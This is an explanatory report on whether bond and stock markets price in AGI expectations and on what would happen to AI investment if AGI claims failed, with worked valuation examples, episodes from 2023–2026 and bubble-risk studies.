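Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures people's impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 5 per cent and γ is 1, r is 7 per cent when g is 2 per cent and 35 per cent when g is 30 per cent. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) also gets 35 per cent for an economy in which AI has raised growth to 30 per cent a year.

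Interest rates should start to rise before the AI exists. The paper assumes that people who are wealthy when the AI arrives will control more of its labour, so everyone wants to build up wealth beforehand. In the main scenarios, this competition pushes one-year rates to between 10 and 16 per cent, against about 3 per cent without it. The result comes from a model of what investors should do if they believe its assumptions, so it isn't evidence that they do believe them.

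Even a modest chance of explosive growth should be visible in bond yields. Suppose rates after inflation are 2 per cent, and investors see a 20 per cent chance that they will jump to 35 per cent in five years and stay there. The price today of a bond that pays $1 in ten years would be:

0.8 × 1.02⁻¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1.02⁻⁵ × 1.35⁻⁵ ≈ $0.70

This corresponds to a yield of about 3.7 per cent instead of 2.

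*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used this kind of reasoning to argue that investors did not expect AGI soon. It points out that interest rates should rise whether the outcome is good or bad, because people who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to save. But low rates could also mean that most bond investors hadn't thought about AGI, which they had much less reason to think about in 2023 than they do now.

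A more direct test is to see how yields move when a new AI model comes out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), cited in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), did this for major releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken each release as a sign that explosive growth was near. In the study's model, the fall means that investors either lowered their growth expectations or came to see extreme outcomes as less likely. However, there were few releases in those two years, and long-term yields also respond to inflation, government borrowing and central banks.

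Bond investors in those years apparently did not expect the kind of change that AI company leaders describe. Enthusiasm for AI shares doesn't contradict this, because a company can earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year even if the world economy grows at its usual rate.

### Six disappointments

Several disappointments since 2023 show how investors react to bad news about AI, but investors did not agree in any of these cases that an AGI claim had failed.

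| Date | News | Price move | Back to the old level | Spending afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 February 2023 | Google's Bard makes a mistake in an advertisement | Alphabet down 7.7% | Early April 2023 | Alphabet's capital spending rose from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023 |
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap model | Nvidia down 17% | June 2025 | Large buyers of chips kept or raised their plans |
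| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 disappoints many users | No visible fall | – | OpenAI kept expanding |
| 19 August 2025 | Study finds that most company pilots bring no return | Nvidia down 3.5%, Nasdaq index down 1.5% | Nasdaq by 28 August | Large companies kept raising their plans |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's growth slows | Suggested valuation down from $2 trillion to $1.5–1.7 trillion | Early December | Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November |
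| October 2026 | Investors grow choosier about data-centre companies | No single figure | Unclear | Firmus pulled back from a planned share sale |

Economists judge how much of a share-price fall is due to one piece of news by first subtracting the movement of the whole market. The Nasdaq fell 1.7 per cent on the day of the Bard error, so about six percentage points of Alphabet's 7.7 per cent fall were specific to the company. This method doesn't help when a company gets several pieces of news at once, or when the news affects the whole market.

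Share prices also react only to surprises. Suppose a company would be worth $2 trillion with AGI by 2028 and $1 trillion without it. If investors think there is a 40 per cent chance of AGI by then, they will pay $1.4 trillion, and they will lose 29 per cent if it clearly fails to arrive. If they think the chance is 5 per cent, they will pay $1.05 trillion and lose only 5 per cent. A small fall after a missed date may therefore mean that investors had stopped believing in the date long before.

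### Bard and DeepSeek

In an advertisement, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value the day the error was reported, far more than the error alone could justify. Microsoft had shown a new version of its Bing search engine the day before, and investors seem to have lost confidence in Google's AI because they thought Microsoft's was pulling ahead. GM later left robotaxis to Waymo in much the same way.

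DeepSeek's success caused a much bigger fall. The Chinese company released a model that reasoned about as well as the best American ones, and reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excluded earlier experiments, staff and the cost of buying the chips. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, at the time the largest one-day loss of any company.

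The chip buyers drew the opposite conclusion. Eight days later, Alphabet said it would raise its capital spending to about $75 billion in 2025, from $52.5 billion the year before. If AI became ten times cheaper to run and customers used twenty times as much, total spending would double. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 per cent the day after their fall, but did not close above their pre-fall price until June. DeepSeek can't explain the whole delay, because President Trump's tariffs sent the entire market down in April.

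### GPT-5 and the study of company pilots

The release of GPT-5 is the closest of these episodes to a missed capability promise. Altman had compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users found it only slightly better than its predecessors, or less pleasant to talk to, and OpenAI quickly restored an older model for paying customers. Yet the Nasdaq rose on the day of the release and reached a record the next day. OpenAI was privately held, but in October its employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in March. Investors may have cared more about how many users OpenAI had than about those users' complaints.

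The fall on 19 August followed press coverage of a study from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study found that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no measurable return from generative AI. The researchers drew on interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses and about 300 public projects. They counted a project as a success only if it had a measurable effect on profit, which many useful tools would not have within a few months.

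A few days earlier, Altman had said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and traders were also waiting for a speech by the head of the US central bank. Shares rose sharply on 22 August, when the head of the bank hinted at lower interest rates. The study was not the only cause of the fall, and the recovery had little to do with better news about AI.

### The episodes of 2026

AI's successes can also push share prices down. On 3 February, shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell almost 20 per cent after Anthropic released tools for legal work. A fall in technology shares therefore does not always mean that investors doubt AI.

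In April Musk missed his deadline for AI smarter than the smartest human. Two months later investors bought shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI. They were also paying for rockets and satellites, so this is only weak evidence that the missed deadline didn't matter. Tesla's shareholders reacted more strongly in July, when Musk and his executives became more cautious about robotaxis.

In October, Anthropic's sales growth disappointed some investors. Its revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter but grew 45 per cent in the third, which led some investors to discuss a valuation $300 billion to $500 billion lower. At that rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on customers who disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, investors were punishing Anthropic for falling behind a competitor,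 as Alphabet's investors did in 2023.

Even a fall of that size is hard to distinguish from ordinary uncertainty about what such a new company is worth. Anthropic's shares dropped below their offer price within a week of going on sale, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune. The company had neither met nor missed an AGI date in those two weeks. The December price implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion, more than investors had discussed before the slowdown.

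The October pullback from data-centre companies is the only one of the six episodes in which investors were reported to be withholding money, which matters more for a funding collapse than falling share prices do. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) cites an Axios report that investors were "pulling back funding" and wanted evidence that their investments would pay off. A JPMorgan analyst said investors were starting to distinguish between companies, business models and ways of raising money. The Australian data-centre company Firmus pulled back from its planned share sale, and National Australia Bank economist Sally Auld described a "reassessment" of the returns people expected from AI.

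These investors asked about profits and debt, and the reports mention no missed AGI date. They also had plenty of money for companies they trusted more. A month after the news about Firmus, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record.

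## What would happen to investment if the AGI claims visibly failed

Investors have never agreed that an AGI claim failed, so any prediction of what they would do is partly guesswork. Their reaction would depend on what went wrong. AGI might be late, with models still improving every few months. Progress might stall while companies kept paying for the models they already had. Or AI might gain the promised abilities but still earn less than it costs to build and run.

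### The money at stake

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and includes some items unrelated to AI.

Fortune reported capital spending plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together the four companies could spend as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that puts all AI-related capital spending at about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects American spending on data centres and related infrastructure to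 pass $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). These figures overlap, so adding them together would count some spending more than once.

Debt pays for a growing part of AI investment. In its Financial Stability Report of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending over five years. It expected about half to come from outside finance, mostly debt, which implies that borrowing would cover between a quarter and a half of the total. The estimate is a year old, and spending plans have grown since. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

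### If AGI is late but models keep improving

Suppose 2029 begins without AGI, but models can finish much longer tasks than they could in 2026. Venture investors would probably be the first to cut funding, and they would do so selectively. They invest in rounds about a year apart, so they can stop without breaking a contract. Start-ups with nothing to sell yet would be most at risk, since the expectation of AGI by that date was the main reason to own them. A laboratory with fast-growing sales could call the missed date a delay, as Musk has done with Tesla's self-driving dates.

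Lenders would hardly react, because a bank that has financed a data centre cares whether the tenant can pay the rent, and a tenant with better models and more customers probably can. Public shareholders would put a lower value on the distant payoff from AGI, unless they had already stopped believing in the predicted date. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, would have little reason to cancel anything while customers were still waiting for computing power.

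A delay is dangerous for a company that signed contracts based on the earlier date. For example, a laboratory might agree in 2026 to rent $100 billion of computing a year from 2029 because it expects sales of $150 billion by then. If its 2029 sales are only $75 billion and take two more years to double, it would be $25 billion short that year before paying any staff. Its forecast would be wrong by only two years, but it would need new money just when investors are disappointed. Anthropic faces a version of this risk because its computing commitments far exceed its contracted sales.

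### If progress stalls while today's products keep selling

A stall would take longer to recognise than a missed date. One weak model could be a mistake by one laboratory, so investors would probably wait until several had released models that were barely better than the last. After that, the people supplying the money would react at different speeds:

1. Public shareholders could sell within days. This makes new shares harder to sell.
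2. Lenders could raise interest rates on new data-centre loans within weeks, above all for small companies that depend on one or two tenants.
3. Venture investors would wait for the next funding round, then offer a lower price or stay out.
4. Hyperscalers would revise their plans at the next quarterly results or annual budget.

Events in October 2026 fit the start of this sequence. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that worries about borrowing costs and AI laboratories' profits pushed down chip shares and the bonds of data-centre companies such as CoreWeave during the week of the International Monetary Fund meetings in Bangkok. Two Australian data-centre companies paused plans to list on the stock market.

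The hyperscalers' cuts would matter most, and they could be large even if no customer left. About four-fifths of Anthropic's computing bill is for research and future models. If Anthropic halved that spending because bigger training runs no longer helped, its bill would fall by 40 per cent. Rivals and freely available models would also catch up with a leader that had stopped improving, which would push prices down.

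Much of the spending would continue for a while even if companies decided to stop. A company can't end a 15-year lease or a long energy contract early without paying for it, and a chip maker may agree to deliver an order later but not to cancel it. It often costs less to finish a half-built data centre than to abandon it. If a hyperscaler planned to spend $200 billion next year and had already signed for $120 billion of that, freezing every new order would cut that year's spending by only 40 per cent, and the deeper cut would come the year after.

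Companies would also keep running the models that people pay for, and would need some new chips to do so. The analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren, whose essay the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI’s double bubble trouble* cites, estimate that about a third of AI capital spending goes on short-lived equipment such as graphics processors. Companies would have to replace this equipment every few years even if nobody built another data centre.

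### If the capability arrives but does not pay

OpenAI or a rival could build a machine that does most office work and still lose money on it. If four companies sold equally good machines, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them. Customers would get most of the benefit, and the companies might never recover what they spent on building the machines. Running the machine could also cost more than the staff it replaced, much as the upkeep of expert systems cancelled out the savings for many buyers in the 1980s.

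A rough calculation gives an idea of the sales needed. Take the $740 billion that four companies plan to spend in 2026, and treat all of it as spending on AI. Suppose a third buys chips that last four years, the rest buys buildings and power equipment that last 20, and investors want a return of 8 per cent a year. The companies then need about $146 billion a year after running costs:

740/3 ÷ 4 + 740 × 2/3 ÷ 20 + 0.08 × 740 ≈ 62 + 25 + 59 = 146

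If the chips last only two years, the figure rises to about $207 billion. Even the lower figure is more than twice Anthropic's yearly rate of sales, and each further year of construction adds another requirement.

Corporate customers would react first, by paying less or switching supplier. Hyperscalers would see this in their accounts and cut the next year's construction. Lenders would be left with loans larger than the value of the buildings they had financed. Existing data centres would mostly keep running, perhaps under new owners, because a finished one is worth operating as long as sales cover electricity and staff. AI use could therefore keep rising through a funding collapse. It would also be hard to blame the collapse on a broken AGI promise, since the laboratories would have built what they said they would.

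### The sell-off of October and November 2026

AI shares have recently fallen sharply without any of these failures. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares lost 47.5 per cent, the Nasdaq index 17.9 per cent and the S&P 500 11.6 per cent.

Reporters did not attribute the November stock market falls to a missed AGI date. *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory* (Fitzgerald, 2026) linked the falls early in the month to expectations of tighter regulation after the US elections. By 20 November, when Nvidia fell 14 per cent in a day, investors were worried about the cost of AI infrastructure and whether companies could earn enough from it, according to *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (Inquisitr, 2026), which cites the news agency UPI.

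So far, share prices have fallen but funding has not collapsed. Anthropic completed its record share sale the day before the worst of the fall. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier. But customers usually order such chips months in advance, so a cut in orders would show up in Nvidia's sales later than in its share price.

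### How a lower chance of AGI affects a company's value

An invented company can show how much investors' belief in AGI might matter. They value it at $1,000 billion. They think its present business is worth $500 billion and that AGI would add $2,500 billion in today's money, with a 20 per cent chance of happening:

value = present business + probability × AGI payoff = 500 + 0.20 × 2,500 = $1,000 billion

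The company can sell new shares worth up to 5 per cent of its value in a year. Lenders will let it owe up to 20 per cent of its value, and it already owes $120 billion. At the start it can therefore raise $50 billion from shares and $80 billion from loans.

| What investors come to believe | Value, billion dollars | Fall in value | New money it can raise, billion dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
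| Original view | 1,000 | – | 130 |
| AGI comes three years later, same chance | 876 | 12% | 99 |
| Chance of AGI falls to 10% | 750 | 25% | 67.5 |
| Chance falls to 10%, and present business is worth a fifth less | 650 | 35% | 42.5 |
| No chance of AGI | 500 | 50% | 5 |

The delay row assumes that investors discount future money at 10 per cent a year. In the last row, the debt limit drops to $100 billion, so the company has to use $20 billion of the $25 billion from new shares to pay off old loans.

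Halving the chance of AGI reduces the company's value by a quarter but reduces the money it can raise by nearly half, because its borrowing limit shrinks while its existing debt stays the same. If the company had no debt at the start, both would fall by a quarter.

The result depends even more on the original split. If AGI accounted for 80 per cent of the value, halving its probability would reduce the value by 40 per cent, and the company could raise $30 billion. If AGI accounted for 20 per cent, the value would fall by 10 per cent, and the company could raise $105 billion. Nobody can observe this split for a real company, and investors in the same company probably disagree about it.

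Real lenders look at cash flow more than share prices, which would soften the effect for a profitable company. A company that pays for its data centres out of profits might not need to raise money. On the other hand, most rows of the example treat the present business and the chance of AGI as separate. A stall in progress would probably damage both, as in the row where the present business also loses a fifth of its value.

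### Official scenarios for an AI correction

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, includes an assessment of what could push the world economy off its expected path. 凤凰网, relaying The Wall Street Journal, describes three scenarios for AI:

- Companies adopt AI widely, productivity rises, and growth is strong with little inflation.
- AI delivers, but chip makers and others can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise at first, and the productivity gains come later.
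- AI falls short of expectations, or AI companies earn far less than expected, and investors lose confidence. Investment falls in the United States, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens.

In the last of these scenarios, global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. The IMF did not call this a forecast or say which scenario was most likely. The scenario counts both a model that disappoints and a model that works but earns little as a loss of confidence, although the two would affect companies differently. It therefore gives an idea of how large the damage could be, but not of what a missed AGI date would do.

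Even in its central forecast, the IMF assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A bust would also hurt the wider economy, because AI investment has been offsetting the economic damage from war in the Middle East (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

According to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026), the IMF names high AI valuations and rising debt among the main risks in its separate report on financial stability, and warns that a correction could spread to global markets through financing links between companies and through investors' holdings.

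In October 2025, the Bank of England warned of a growing risk that share prices would fall. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* notes that Goldman Sachs published a report with a different conclusion on the same day. Unlike the IMF, the Bank gave a judgement about risk without a worked scenario. More than a year later, investors who had sold on that warning would have missed a large rise in share prices before the autumn falls.

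### Estimates of whether AI is in a bubble

A bubble is a period when prices are higher than any reasonable profit forecast can justify. In November 2026 London Business School publicised a study that put the chance of an AI bubble at up to 97 per cent as of that September.

The economists, from the School and the University of Cambridge, used language models to read about 796,000 articles that *The Economist* published between 1843 and 2013. Wilkins says in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (2026) that the models found substantive discussion of financial markets in about 468,000 of them and scored each for signs of speculation. The team compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), and extended the resulting index to 2026.

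They then fed the scores into three statistical models. The 97 per cent figure comes from a dynamic factor model, which looks for a common trend behind many separate indicators. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) reports that the same model gave 92 per cent at the peak of the dot-com bubble, while Wilkins gives 94. The other two models each put the chance of an AI bubble at about 40 per cent. Weighting all three equally gives about 59 per cent, which is still high.

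*AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that none of these figures is the chance of an imminent crash. The title of the School's own article, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), goes well beyond the estimate. Financial journalists also tend to overstate the risk. According to *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (中财网, 2026), their articles have on average implied a 20 per cent chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7 per cent of the time. If the unusually loud warnings of 2026 meant three times the normal risk, the chance of a crash within six months would be about 17 per cent.

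中财网 says that the index reduced the error in forecasting the Nasdaq's return over the next year by only 11 per cent. The Economist similarly finds that when shares are expensive compared with past earnings, returns over the next ten years tend to be poor, but that how expensive they are does not predict returns over the next year.

Wang and Chen think it is a mistake to ask whether AI as a whole is in a bubble. They judge each layer of the industry separately and call the overall pattern "localized bubble dynamics". The largest chip and infrastructure companies have high sales and profits to support their share prices. Private model developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects look much more fragile.

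Wang and Chen measure the excess as log(price) − log(estimated value), which is zero when the two are equal. The value is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on assumed growth. Suppose a company produces $10 billion of cash a year and investors want a 9 per cent return. If the cash grows by 5 per cent a year for ever, the company is worth $250 billion (10 ÷ 0.04). If it grows by 6 per cent, the company is worth $333 billion (10 ÷ 0.03). At a price of $333 billion, an analyst who assumes 5 per cent growth finds an excess of 0.29, while one who assumes 6 per cent finds none. Wang and Chen acknowledge this problem and propose combining several kinds of test. Their paper is mainly a review and a plan for such tests, so their verdict on each layer is an informed judgement.

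### A model in which booms repeat

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model in which booms and busts arise without anyone breaking a promise. One part of it follows supply (x), demand (y) and investment (z) for a single product. A dash marks the rate of change:

- x′ = bz − dx
- y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy
- z′ = αxy − cz

Investment creates supply, which fades if nobody renews it. Demand grows towards a ceiling, u, and falls as supply satisfies it. Sales, αxy, attract more investment. Because supply lags investment, investors can keep adding capacity after demand has started to fall.

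A large potential market makes this worse. If b, c, d, r and α all equal 1, the market settles down when u is between 1 and about 5.4, but keeps swinging between boom and bust when u is higher.

The other part of the model is a network of related technologies, in which growth in one raises the limit on how far its neighbours can grow. Better chips, for example, let people do more with language models. When Roman and Bertolotti combined the two parts, too much investment or too rapid a spread between technologies produced chaotic cycles whose timing is practically impossible to forecast. The combined model reproduced the boom and bust in sales of non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible.

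The model shows that a sound technology can go through repeated busts, but it can't predict whether AI is about to have one. In the model, investment responds only to sales. It doesn't include lenders, leases or forecasts, so it could represent a missed AGI date only by changing one of its other numbers, such as lowering the maximum demand. Non-fungible tokens are also a poor stand-in for AI, because few people bought them to get work done.

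### Would the big companies absorb the shock?

The best argument that a missed date would do limited damage is that AI now has customers and rich owners. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta generated roughly $550 billion in operating cash in their 2025 financial years. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the ratings agency Moody's, told The Wall Street Journal that the large hyperscalers entered this boom with plenty of cash. Alphabet has shown with Waymo that it can wait years for a technology to pay off. If all four returned to their 2025 spending, they would be cutting their 2026 plans by 45 per cent, but they would still be spending $410 billion a year and none would have given up on AI.

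The promises are too vague to fail on a single day, so investors could also lower their expectations gradually. Mathis raises the possibility of such a soft landing.

People who expect a wider collapse point out that the richest companies are only one part of the system. A data-centre company may borrow because a laboratory has promised to rent its building, and the laboratory may be relying on money it has yet to raise from investors. Suppose the laboratory owes $10 billion a year in rent, and the data-centre company spends $1 billion of that on running costs and $8 billion on debt payments. If the laboratory can pay only $7 billion, the data-centre company is $2 billion short and may default. Banks would then scrutinise every similar loan, including those to companies with reliable tenants.

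Laboratories, landlords, chip makers and lenders have all relied on similar forecasts of demand, so bad news about demand reaches them together and is more likely to put several of them in trouble at the same time. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, thinks expectations are now too high. She fears that people will pull out in disappointment if AI doesn't raise productivity immediately, even though its long-term benefits may be larger than they expect.

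The argument about rich owners seems stronger if AGI is merely late, because sales would keep growing and few lenders would have a reason to leave. If AI works but earns too little, the argument about debt seems stronger, since the loans would go bad however capable the models were. If progress stalled, either argument could hold, depending on how much companies had borrowed before anyone noticed.

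In all three situations the independent laboratories are at greater risk than the hyperscalers, because they need outside money and have promised to spend so much of it. AI safety research would probably lose funding too, since the laboratories pay for much of it. Microsoft or Amazon could buy a failing laboratory's models and staff cheaply and keep selling its products, so customers might notice little change while investors lost most of their money.
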